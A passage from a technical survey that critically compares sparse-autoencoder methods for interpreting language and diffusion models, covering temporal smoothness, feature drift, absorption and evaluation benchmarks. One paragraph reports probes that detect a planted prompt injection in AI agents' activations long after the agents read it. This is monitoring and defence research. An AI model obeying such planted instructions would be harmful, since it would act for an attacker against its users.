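If the dictionary is frozen, the same latents measure the network before and after further training, so differences between dictionary seeds cannot be mistaken for drift. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses an already trained, frozen SAE to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a language model loses earlier abilities as it learns new tasks. The penalty regularises the language model, not the SAE.

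The drift of latent $i$ is the average change in its activation over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of inputs:

$$d_i(\theta; \mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\,\big|f_i(x;\theta) - f_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $f_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the activation in an earlier version of the network. The method minimises the loss on the new task subject to two conditions:

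$$d_i(\theta;\mathcal{S}) \le \varepsilon_s \ \text{ for latents to preserve}, \qquad d_i(\theta;\mathcal{D}) \ge \varepsilon_p m_i \ \text{ for latents the task uses}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the new task's data and $m_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the task uses latent $i$ or latents with similar decoder directions. The second condition prevents the network from keeping everything fixed and learning nothing. Training replaces both conditions with squared-hinge penalties, which grow with the square of any violation and are zero otherwise. For example, with $\varepsilon_s = 0.1$, a drift of 0.05 adds nothing to the loss, while a drift of 0.3 adds 0.04 times the penalty's weight.

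One version of the method stores 200 sequences from each earlier task and limits how much every latent drifts on those sequences. The other stores no earlier data and limits how much the latents that the new task doesn't use drift on that task's inputs. It keeps 197 KB per task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that penalises changes to important weights, needed 6.5 GB.

Ning and colleagues tested both versions with Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B on TRACE, a sequence of varied tasks, and with Gemma alone on a biomedical sequence. The version with stored sequences performed as well as or better than an earlier method that trains the latents to reproduce their stored activations, and used about a third of the compute per step. The version without stored data had the highest average performance among methods that keep no earlier data and add no parameters for each task, though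 its lead over EWC on TRACE with Gemma was within the variation between seeds.

Their analysis also supports protecting latents rather than weights, because latents are more selective, though far from perfectly so. Protecting one task's weights constrained other tasks' features 0.91 to 0.96 times as much as the protected task's own features. With latents, the ratio was 0.43 to 0.61.

The drift formula averages over tokens, so losing a rare feature barely changes its value. If a latent fires at strength 5 on one token in 1,000 and then disappears, its mean drift is only 0.005. The version without stored data can also miss damage to a latent needed only for an earlier task, because that latent may be inactive on the new task's inputs both before and after the damage. Neither version can measure changes in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to represent.

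### Choosing latents by their history during SAE training

The dictionary itself also changes while an SAE trains, and Adaptive Temporal Masking (ATM) uses each latent's recent history to decide whether to keep it active. Li and Ren (2025), in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, base the decision on moving averages, which they update at every training step:

$$A_t = \beta A_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the latent's average activation in the current batch. A larger $\beta$ gives a longer memory. If a latent that had always fired at strength 1 fell silent, its average after ten steps would be 0.35 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.90 with $\beta = 0.99$. A fast and a slow average together can therefore distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting decline.

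In the conference abstract, Li and Ren describe such a pair. Their full paper instead uses a single rate, which it gives as 0.9 in one place and 0.99 in another. It multiplies the average activation by a moving average of how strongly the latent affects the reconstruction loss. The product is the latent's importance $I$, and a latent below a threshold $\vartheta$ is switched off with probability

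$$1 - e^{-r(\vartheta - I)/\vartheta}$$

ATM's mask could plausibly reduce absorption because it depends on a latent's importance over many batches, so a generally useful latent would be kept. TopK ranks latents separately on every input, so a "starts with S" latent can be dropped whenever the "short" latent fires. But ATM's loss also includes an L1 penalty, which still rewards absorption.

Li and Ren trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5 million tokens. The last column gives the average accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent:

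| SAE | L0 | Absorption score | Explained variance | Single-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM | 3,280 | 0.0068 | 0.910 | 0.716 |
| JumpReLU | 2,666 | 0.0114 | 0.734 | 0.715 |
| TopK | 40 | 0.1402 | 0.602 | 0.770 |

ATM's absorption score was about a twentieth of TopK's, but ATM had 82 times as many active latents, and absorption usually falls as L0 rises. ATM's L0 of 3,280 exceeds the 2,304 dimensions of the activations, so the code is hardly sparse. The mask can do little to make it sparser, because with the reported $r = 0.5$ it switches off even a latent of zero importance only 39 per cent of the time.

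JumpReLU is a closer comparison, and ATM's score was 40 per cent lower than JumpReLU's. But the absolute difference is 0.0046, and the paper gives one value per method without a margin of error. Li and Ren present the result as greater feature stability, but they measured neither drift during training nor agreement between seeds.

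## What happens when features are made to change slowly over a sequence?

"Stability" here means that latents change smoothly across tokens or across the steps of image generation. Researchers can make latents much smoother over a text with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. It is harder to tell whether this smoothness reflects something in the network or was imposed by their method.

### Slow meaning, fast grammar

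A passage about photosynthesis stays on the subject of plants for many tokens, while its grammar changes with almost every word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) makes two assumptions based on this pattern. The first is that each activation vector contains high-level information, which is nearly the same at every token of a passage, and low-level information about the current token. The second is that the high-level information alone is enough to reconstruct most of the vector.

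Their Temporal SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which the first 20 per cent are high-level. As in a two-level Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and then the whole dictionary must do so. A further term encourages the high-level latents to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. It uses a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbours from the training text. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations on the later token of pair $i$ and those on the earlier token of pair $j$. The contrastive loss is

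$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ji}}}$$

The first half of the temporal term is low when each later token's code resembles its own predecessor's code more than those of the other predecessors in the batch. The second half makes the same comparison between each earlier token and the later tokens. The full loss adds this term, with a weight of 1, to the two reconstruction errors. The low-level latents have no temporal term, so they can represent information that fluctuates.

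### Why the loss compares different passages

A simpler penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' high-level activations would be zero for latents that never change, whatever the text. The contrastive loss does not fall when latents are constant. With two pairs in a batch, constant latents make every cosine 1, so each half of the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as if no two codes had anything in common. If each code matches its partner and shares nothing with the other pair, each half falls to $\ln(1 + 1/e) \approx 0.31$.

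In a batch of 1,000 pairs, the corresponding values are 6.91 and 5.91. The difference can never exceed about 1, because SAE activations are never negative and so the cosine between two codes can't be either. Bhalla and colleagues note that the usual contrastive loss suits spaces where the cosine can be negative, and they sketch an alternative.

Training rewards anything that neighbouring tokens share and other passages lack. This could be a topic, but also a language, a page format or a recurring name, because no term in the loss measures meaning. The loss even pushes apart the codes of two unrelated biology texts in the same batch.

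### Measuring smoothness

To score smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take the $n'$ latents that fire at least once in a sequence, find each one's largest jump relative to the change in the network's activation vector, and average the results:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \max_t \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_{t-1})|}{\|\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1}\|_2}$$

They then average over sequences. A lower score means smoother latents. The denominator makes allowance for moments when the network's own state changes sharply.

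The score depends only on a latent's largest jump, so a latent that stays on can score the same as one that flickers. Suppose the activation vector changes by 10 at every token. A latent with activations 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 has a largest jump of 4, so it scores 0.4. A latent with activations 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 also scores 0.4, although it jumps four times instead of twice. So does a latent that switches from 0 to 4 just once, exactly where the topic changes. The score also depends on scale. Halving a latent's activations and doubling the length of its decoder direction would halve its score but leave every reconstruction unchanged.

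The high-level latents of the Temporal SAE were smoother than the corresponding latents of a Matryoshka SAE:

| Network | SAE | Explained variance | Smoothness, all latents | First 20% of latents | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
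| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

Reconstruction was barely worse, but the dictionary as a whole was no smoother than an ordinary one, because the low-level latents became less smooth. The contrastive loss seems to have separated smooth latents from less smooth ones more than it increased overall smoothness.

Bhalla and colleagues also calculated scores that use a latent's activation across the whole sequence, so they can detect flicker. On Gemma, a wavelet score, which compares fast with slow variation, was 3.85 for the high-level latents and 7.94 for the first 20 per cent of the Matryoshka SAE. A similar score based on frequencies differed much less between the two, at 0.75 and 0.77.

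*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes an independent rerun that only partly reproduced the earlier result. A Temporal SAE on Gemma again scored 0.10 for high-level latents and 0.15 for low-level ones, but on Pythia the order was reversed, with 0.18 for high-level latents and 0.11 for low-level ones. The rerun weighted the two reconstruction errors by 0.2 and 0.8, which could explain the reversal, but so could a mix-up of columns.

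A Temporal SAE encodes each token separately, so a latent can stay active for 50 tokens only if the network's activations contain something for it to detect at every one. The training loss can therefore only favour directions that are already steady in those activations. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts end to end, most of the strongest latents switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing into the next text. Because the encoder receives only the current token's activations, those activations must still have contained information about the earlier text.

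### Do the smooth latents represent meaning?

Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' codes for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes predicted each question's subject (a stand-in for semantics), which question a token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). The Temporal SAE beat the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on subject and context, and did about as well on part of speech.

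Two variants trained on Pythia help to explain the gain. Replacing the contrastive loss with the squared difference lowered the accuracy of probes on five latents by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for context. It also worsened the smoothness score of the high-level latents by 0.07, which is surprising because the squared difference penalises jumps. The other variant compared each token with a random earlier token from the same passage instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy rose by 0.11 for context but fell by 0.02 for subject and 0.10 for part of speech. The longer-range comparison therefore made the latents more useful for identifying a passage but not its topic, as one might expect from a loss that separates all passages alike.

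The high-level and low-level latents are also less specialised than their names suggest. Each group could predict part of speech on its own, about equally well. The high-level latents must reconstruct each activation vector without the low-level ones, so they must encode information about the current token.

The contrastive loss did not reduce absorption. On the first-letter test, the absorption rate was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, each with a spread of 0.16. The Temporal SAE had slightly more main latents per letter (2.19 versus 1.96), although the paper's text describes it as having fewer.

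### Letting each latent learn its own timescale

A Temporal SAE's designer decides in advance how many latents should be slow. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* first asks whether ordinary SAEs already contain slow latents. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the dot product of the activation vector at token $t$ with latent $j$'s decoder direction. The latent's persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid \text{latent } j \text{ fires at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid \text{latent } j \text{ fires at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

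If the dot product averages 1 over all text, 5 where the latent fires and 2 sixteen tokens later, then $R_j(16) = 0.25$.

In BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, persistence declined slowly on natural documents and quickly on a control text made of sentences from different documents. In the fitted curves, about 26 per cent of the persistence at one token remained at 64 tokens in natural documents, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the control. These SAEs had no temporal term in their loss, so this is the best evidence that features are somewhat steady even without training for it. It does not show that each latent's concept persists, because related concepts with overlapping directions would also raise the dot product.

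The Persistent SAE adds a memory. Its encoder produces sparse activations $a_j^{(t)}$ as usual, but the decoder reads a running average of them:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Each latent has a learned coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. With $\lambda_j = 0$, the latent behaves as in an ordinary SAE. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a single activation of 4 raises the average to 0.4, which then fades to 0.36, 0.32 and so on.

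The loss does not reward smoothness, so a high coefficient should develop only where memory helps reconstruction. The learned coefficients depended little on their starting values. On Pythia-160M, starting values from 0.1 to 0.9 all led to medians between 0.134 and 0.142. When all latents had to share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, close to no memory, so most latents evidently gain little from memory. Larger networks had slower latents, with a median coefficient of 0.34 on Pythia-12B.

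However, memory can improve reconstruction whether or not the latents represent slow concepts, because the sparsity limit applies to the activations and not to their running averages. On Gemma, about 23 latents fired per token, but about 560 had a non-zero average. With all of these, the decoder explained 0.725 of the variance, almost the same as a BatchTopK SAE (0.729). With only the 20 largest, it explained 0.689, compared with 0.717 for BatchTopK. The remnants of earlier activations therefore contribute to reconstruction, so the training objective favours keeping them.

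The timescales are also short. On Pythia-160M, 95 per cent of the coefficients are below about 0.45, and at that value less than 1 per cent of an activation is left after six tokens. The highest coefficient among the published Gemma examples is 0.918, which halves an activation's effect in about eight tokens. (Three of the five Pythia examples labelled as belonging to the slowest 1 per cent have coefficients below 0.39, so the examples and the distribution may come from different runs.)

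### How much does averaging explain?

The running averages of the slowest 1 per cent of latents had smoothness scores of 0.047 on Pythia and 0.034 on Gemma, far below the 0.14 to 0.15 of ordinary SAEs (lower is smoother). But before averaging, the same latents' activations scored 0.206 and 0.263, so they were less smooth than those of ordinary SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that the averages are smooth partly by construction, since the formula multiplies every change by $1 - \lambda_j$. Some of the roughness before averaging may arise because these latents need larger activations, which mean larger jumps. A latent with a coefficient of 0.9, for example, needs an activation of 40 to raise its average by 4 in one token.

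A comparison with simpler forms of averaging shows what learning the timescales adds. The experimenters joined MMLU passages on different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject from the codes of Gemma SAEs. The table gives the probe's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The probe used either all the latents or 1 per cent of them, chosen as the slowest in the last two rows and at random in the others.

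| Code | Explained variance | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, coefficients learned afterwards | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A probe that can use every latent identifies the subject better from an ordinary SAE with a fixed running average than from the Persistent SAE. The subject is constant within each passage, so any average over recent tokens helps the probe. But the fixed average ruins reconstruction, while the Persistent SAE keeps it intact and gathers the subject information into a small set of latents that the researcher can find without labels. A random 1 per cent of its latents scored only 0.56. It would be useful to know how well an averaged BatchTopK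 SAE performs when its latents are chosen by measured persistence $R_j$ instead of at random.

A test on text from AI agents suggests that memory in the SAE is not the only source of persistence. Some of the agents had read a planted instruction (a prompt injection) but had not carried it out. The experimenters trained probes to detect the injection at its last token and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary SAEs and on fast latents fell towards chance, while probes on slow latents kept a clearer signal. Even with a coefficient of 0.918, the original activation would have shrunk by a factor of about $10^{13}$ after 350 tokens. Unless the relevant latents were much slower than the published examples, they must have fired again in response to the network's later activations. Those activations could contain a memory of the injection, but the agent's own later text may also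 have revealed it.

### Separating what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method proposed in *Priors in Time*, divides the code for each token instead of dividing the dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = D\big(\mathbf{z}_{\text{pred},t} + \mathbf{z}_{\text{novel},t}\big)$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code $\mathbf{z}_{\text{pred}}$ from a weighted combination of earlier tokens. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then encodes the remainder as the novel code, and only the novel code has to be sparse. The current activation vector helps determine the weights on earlier tokens, so "predictable" does not mean that the layer forecasts the token before seeing it.

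On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE, between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the type of text. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance by itself, compared with 64 to 66 per cent for the novel part. A constant vector present in every activation would produce this pattern, because it would be large and perfectly predictable but have no variance. The predictable part's length is therefore a poor measure of how much information it contains about context.

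The predictable code mostly captures slow change, and the novel code mostly captures fast change. The experimenters split the activations' variation over time into a slow half and a fast half, then measured how similar each code was to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half, and the novel code's scores were nearly the reverse. A TopK SAE scored 0.35 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half, so it captured both, but more of the fast change.

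Averaging accounts for part of the smoothness here too. If the attention layer weighted 100 earlier tokens equally, a new token would change the average by only about 1 per cent, whatever the text was about. The experiments on 50 synthetic stories with known events are more informative. Predictable codes for tokens from the same event were much more alike than codes for tokens from different events, while ordinary SAE codes showed little difference. But tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, and averaging alone could make their codes more alike, so a moving average of ordinary codes would be a useful baseline.

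A latent that stays active for many tokens may represent grammar rather than a topic, because a grammatical relation can extend over a whole sentence. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" for a noun, but it is the verb. The method's predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the codes of ordinary SAEs followed the misleading one. The comparison covered 50 such sentences and unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat".

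Reproducing the reconstruction quality of Temporal Feature Analysis may take more training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested it with half as many tokens as the original work and on a different layer. In that comparison, it explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, while BatchTopK explained 73%. Its attention layer added about 1.07 billion parameters, and its full code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, so most of the code is not sparse.

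### Does a concept have to be present at every token?

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the premise from another direction. They observe that latents for concepts in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions in a text instead of varying smoothly, although they give no measurements. Their alternative is to average the network's activation vectors over one turn of a conversation, meaning one participant's message, and to train a BatchTopK SAE on the averages:

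$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{x}_t$$

Averaging removes most of the differences between tokens but does not constrain the order in which a concept appears. A concept with strengths 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 over five tokens has the same average, 2.4, as one with strengths 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. A contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens would favour the first pattern.

Features that change slowly lose detail about individual tokens. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a turn-averaged SAE reconstructed averages with an error of 0.097 relative to their squared length. Its error on single tokens was 1.8, worse than the 1.0 it would get by always outputting zero. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the average and the whole dictionary must reconstruct each token. Its errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.162 on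 tokens for an ordinary SAE. A single dictionary can therefore reconstruct both averages and tokens with modestly higher errors than separate dictionaries.

The observation about scattered positions shows that the premise behind Temporal SAEs combines two claims, that a text's topic lasts for many tokens and that the network represents the topic at every one of them. The first claim is true of most writing, but it does not imply the second. A language model's attention layers can read earlier positions, so it could store the topic at a few of them and look it up when needed. Der and colleagues cite earlier work in which the activation at a full stop contained a summary of the preceding sentence.

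The Persistent SAE's results are consistent with this. Its slower latents fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and its faster latents on nouns. The slowest latents' activations were also rougher than those of an ordinary SAE until the running average smoothed them. The detectors for slow information therefore seem to work intermittently.

But a latent that fires intermittently may be responding to a fairly steady signal, because BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations. If a concept's strength is 5, 2, 2, 5, 2 over five tokens and the cutoff is 3, the latent's activations are 5, 0, 0, 5, 0. The measurements of $R_j$ partly support this explanation, because the signal along a latent's direction stays above its usual level after the latent fires. However, they average over all later tokens, including those on which the latent fires again, so they do not show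 how much of the signal remains while the latent is inactive.

Measuring the signal only at silent positions, for concepts with known labels, would help to settle whether the network still represents a concept there. If the signal is weak but present, a Temporal SAE could learn to detect it, and its smooth latents would describe the network accurately. If the signal is absent, an SAE that reads one token at a time cannot produce a smooth latent for that concept, and the contrastive loss would favour other concepts. Running averages and turn averages would still be smooth, but they would describe the passage rather than the network's state at each token.

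### Denoising steps instead of tokens

An image-generating diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, so each position in an internal layer produces a sequence of activation vectors, one per step. Ordinary SAEs usually encode the steps separately, which allows splitting and absorption to occur over time. In temporal splitting, a concept such as "cat" has one latent for early steps and another for late steps. In temporal absorption, a general "cat" latent does not activate at certain steps because a latent specific to those steps represents the concept instead.

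Trajectory-aware SAEs, tested on the image generator FLUX.1-dev, give each latent a persistence coefficient that carries its activity from one denoising step to the next. This makes it easier to follow one concept through the whole process and reduces the need for separate early and late latents. However, any such memory delays a latent's response. With the Persistent SAE's formula and a coefficient of 0.9, a latent that starts firing steadily reaches only 47 per cent of its full strength after six steps. A smooth rise could therefore reflect the coefficient rather than a gradual change in the image.

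Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, take the opposite approach and remove the smooth part before training the SAE. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, much of the activation at one step is a linear function of the activation at the previous one, so the steadiness exists whether or not an SAE represents it. They fit a linear prediction for each transition and keep only the part it misses, the residual:

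$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (W_i\,\mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i)$$

The SAE receives the first activation vector and all later residuals, and encodes the whole trajectory in a single sparse code. Suppose a concept appears at the third of six steps with strength 1, and the network retains 90 per cent of it at each later step. The raw trajectory is 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, but the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A latent trained on raw trajectories must reproduce all four nonzero values, while one trained on residuals needs only the value that marks when the concept appeared. The linear predictions can then convert the latent's direction back into a full trajectory.

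Yeung and colleagues trained such SAEs on 50,000 generated images, using six of the 50 denoising steps. Their residualised SAE explained 0.31 of the variance in the residuals, compared with 0.18 for an SAE trained on raw trajectories. It explained less of the variance in the raw activations (0.47 compared with 0.58), partly because an error at one step carries over into all later ones. Training on residuals is also mathematically the same as training on raw trajectories with a different measure of error, so each SAE does better on the measure it was trained to minimise.

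The residualised latents were also more concentrated in time. In 59 per cent of them, at least three fifths of the squared change fell on a single one of the five transitions, compared with 37 per cent for the SAE trained on raw trajectories. This calculation used plain differences between steps, so the linear predictions did not produce the result directly. But this concentration alone does not show that concepts enter an image abruptly, because the training loss still favours latents that act at one transition.

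Yeung and colleagues switched the text prompt at a known step during generation and report that they could identify the step from the latents that changed most. This is a stronger test than a smoothness score because the researchers controlled when the change happened. However, the encoder needs the complete trajectory, so it can produce the code only after the image is finished. Each latent also has a fixed time course at a given position in the image. If a concept enters early in one image and late in another, the dictionary may need two latents for it, which is another form of temporal splitting.

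## Do these penalties make features easier to interpret and use?

Penalties for diversity and for stability, which in this section means agreement across seeds, have so far had little effect on how accurately people or language models can describe individual latents. Some make it easier to remove a concept from a network's activations or swap it for another, but the gain varies widely between tests.

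### How a description gets a score

Most papers measure interpretability with an autointerp score. Korznikov and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE, excluding dead ones, and showed GPT-4o-mini up to ten of the texts that activated each latent most strongly. The model wrote a short description of the latent, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the model used this description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. Fifty of these texts activated it, at varying strengths, and fifty were random texts that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

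Jin and colleagues used 128 latents per SAE. Their explainer saw 15 texts, and their judge, GPT-5-mini, had to predict which of 15 other texts would activate the latent. In their printed example, the latent responds to round or circular shapes, and six of the 15 test texts contain a matching word. A judge that always predicted no activation would be right about 60 per cent of the time on this latent. Scores in the two papers therefore have different baselines and can only be meaningfully compared within each paper.

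Jin and colleagues also compared the judge, GPT-5-mini, with three human annotators, who wrote their own descriptions of 30 latents and made 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is expected when both are usually right, but if each were right 93 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree only 87 per cent of the time, so people and model apparently failed on the same texts. The correlation between human and model scores for individual latents averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. Using GPT-5 as the judge gave similar results. This is good evidence that the language model can stand in for a person at this task, but it does not show that the task measures everything a person would want from a latent.

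### How researchers test usefulness

An accurately described latent may still be of little use, for instance if the network also carries the same information elsewhere. *SAEBench* therefore includes several tests on known concepts.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept such as positive sentiment. It selects the latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on them, and reports the classifier's accuracy.

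Spurious-correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a flaw. Suppose most of the nurses in its training data are women and most of the professors are men, so that it predicts profession partly from gender. The experimenters set the latents that seem to encode gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy there is $A_0$ before the change and $A_1$ after it, and a classifier trained without the flaw reaches $A^*$, the score is

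$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A^* - A_0}$$

With accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the score is 0.33, so removing the latents repaired a third of the damage.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. The experimenters switch off the latents for one class and compare the effect on the accuracy of that class's classifier with the average effect on the others. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for that classifier and by an average of 2 for the others, the score is 0.08.

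RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, they might replace the latents for Paris's country with those for Tokyo's, then check whether the language model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall.

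Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the network's activations during text generation to try to move the output towards the latent's concept.

### Descriptions are about as accurate as before

Korznikov and colleagues found comparable autointerp scores for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at every L0 they tried. Jin and colleagues compared methods more precisely by repeating the training with five seeds. BatchTopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and C2R all scored 0.931, and OrtSAE scored 0.930. The 95 per cent intervals ranged from ±0.005 to ±0.012, much wider than any difference between the methods.

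Results from single runs are less consistent. C2R scored highest of the four on Qwen3-8B, on layer 20 of Gemma and with a different training text, but the Matryoshka SAE scored highest on Llama-3-8B, at 0.955. With twice as much training text, the Matryoshka SAE scored lowest, at 0.887. These rankings follow no obvious pattern, and variation between runs could produce most of them.

Jin and colleagues saw a larger effect when they added C2R to other types of SAE. The score rose from 0.876 to 0.923 for TopK, and from 0.676 to 0.758 for AbsTopK, whose latents can be negative. The TopK gain may partly reflect a baseline that was low by chance, since ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.920 and 0.931 in two other settings. AbsTopK's low scores are less surprising, because a latent that is positive for one concept and negative for another is hard to describe in one sentence.

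Miller and colleagues tested their penalty on all pairs of latents in a different format. They gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of 300 latents and asked which of five text snippets each one matched best. It chose correctly 37 to 47 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. With such a weak judge, the test could easily have missed differences.

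### Why the score hardly responds to absorption

A method can remove two thirds of the absorption in a dictionary without making its latents easier to describe, probably because of how autointerp selects its texts.

A latent described as "words starting with S" might fail to fire on "short". The fifty activating texts in OrtSAE's test cannot reveal this gap because they are drawn from places where the latent fires. A random text reveals it only if it contains "short" and no other word that activates the latent. If one in a hundred non-activating texts meets this condition, the gap causes an average of half a mistake in 100 predictions and lowers the score by 0.005. The latent for "short" will also score well, since its activations match its description. The test does not show that its decoder direction also carries "starts with S".

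Jin and colleagues' results with different penalty strengths support this. Raising C2R's coefficient from 0 to 10 removed more than three quarters of the absorption, while the autointerp score went from 0.920 to 0.917. The score was highest, at 0.950, with a coefficient of 0.5, which barely reduced absorption.

The C2R ablations are more worrying for anyone who relies on autointerp alone. The version without the cosine weight had the best autointerp score in the paper, 0.987, but reconstructed far worse than the full method. The paper doesn't explain this, but a dictionary restricted to simple patterns, such as single words, would be easy to describe and would miss much of what the network represents. A high autointerp score is therefore evidence of a good dictionary only if reconstruction is also good.

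The obvious control would be a dictionary of random directions, or one whose decoder stays frozen at its initial values while the encoder trains. If its latents scored 0.90, a trained SAE's 0.93 would mean much less than it seems to. None of the papers on OrtSAE, C2R, weight regularisation or isolated interventions reports a score for such a control. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest when they found that many latents were still describable in an untrained GPT-2, but they randomised the network rather than the dictionary.

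### Removing a concept

SCR is the test on which OrtSAE's authors claim an improvement. Their results for layer 20, at an L0 of 70, are as follows:

| SAE | SCR, Gemma-2-2B | SCR, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| BatchTopK | 0.308 | 0.103 |
| OrtSAE | 0.322 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka | 0.385 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE improves on BatchTopK by 0.014 (5 per cent) on Gemma and by 0.048 (47 per cent) on Llama. The abstract reports a 6 per cent improvement, which is close to the Gemma result but far below the Llama result. The Matryoshka SAE gained considerably more on both networks. Korznikov and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small difference on Gemma may be noise.

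Jin and colleagues ran SCR and TPP on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at $K = 100$:

| SAE | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| BatchTopK | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 | 0.037 |

Here OrtSAE more than doubled BatchTopK's SCR score. This advantage is more credible because a separate group also found it, in a paper proposing a rival method. The absolute values are much lower than in the other table, but the two studies used different layers and sparsity levels, and the score also depends on how many latents the experimenters remove.

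TPP scores are small for every method. Even with the Matryoshka SAE, removing the latents for one class lowered the accuracy of that class's classifier by only 3.7 percentage points more than it lowered the accuracy of the others. Jin and colleagues call C2R's results comparable to Matryoshka's. That is reasonable for SCR but generous for TPP, where C2R's score is 39 per cent lower.

Absorption predicts how the SAEs rank on these gains much better than the spread of their decoder directions does. OrtSAE and C2R both have a lower mean nearest-neighbour cosine than the Matryoshka SAE, meaning their directions are more spread out, but they do not beat it. On layer 20 of both networks, ranking the four SAEs from least to most absorption gives exactly their ranking on SCR. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, ranking by absorption also gives the ranking on TPP, and on SCR it misplaces only TopK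 and BatchTopK.

Absorption could plausibly explain this. If a dictionary has one latent that fires whenever gender is present, switching it off removes most of the gender information. But when latents for particular names and job titles have absorbed some of that information, the classifier can still use it. Orthogonality penalties would then help to the extent that they reduce absorption. Each comparison includes only four or five SAEs, so other differences between the methods could also explain the pattern. For example, a Matryoshka SAE's early latents are designed to cover general concepts, such as gender.

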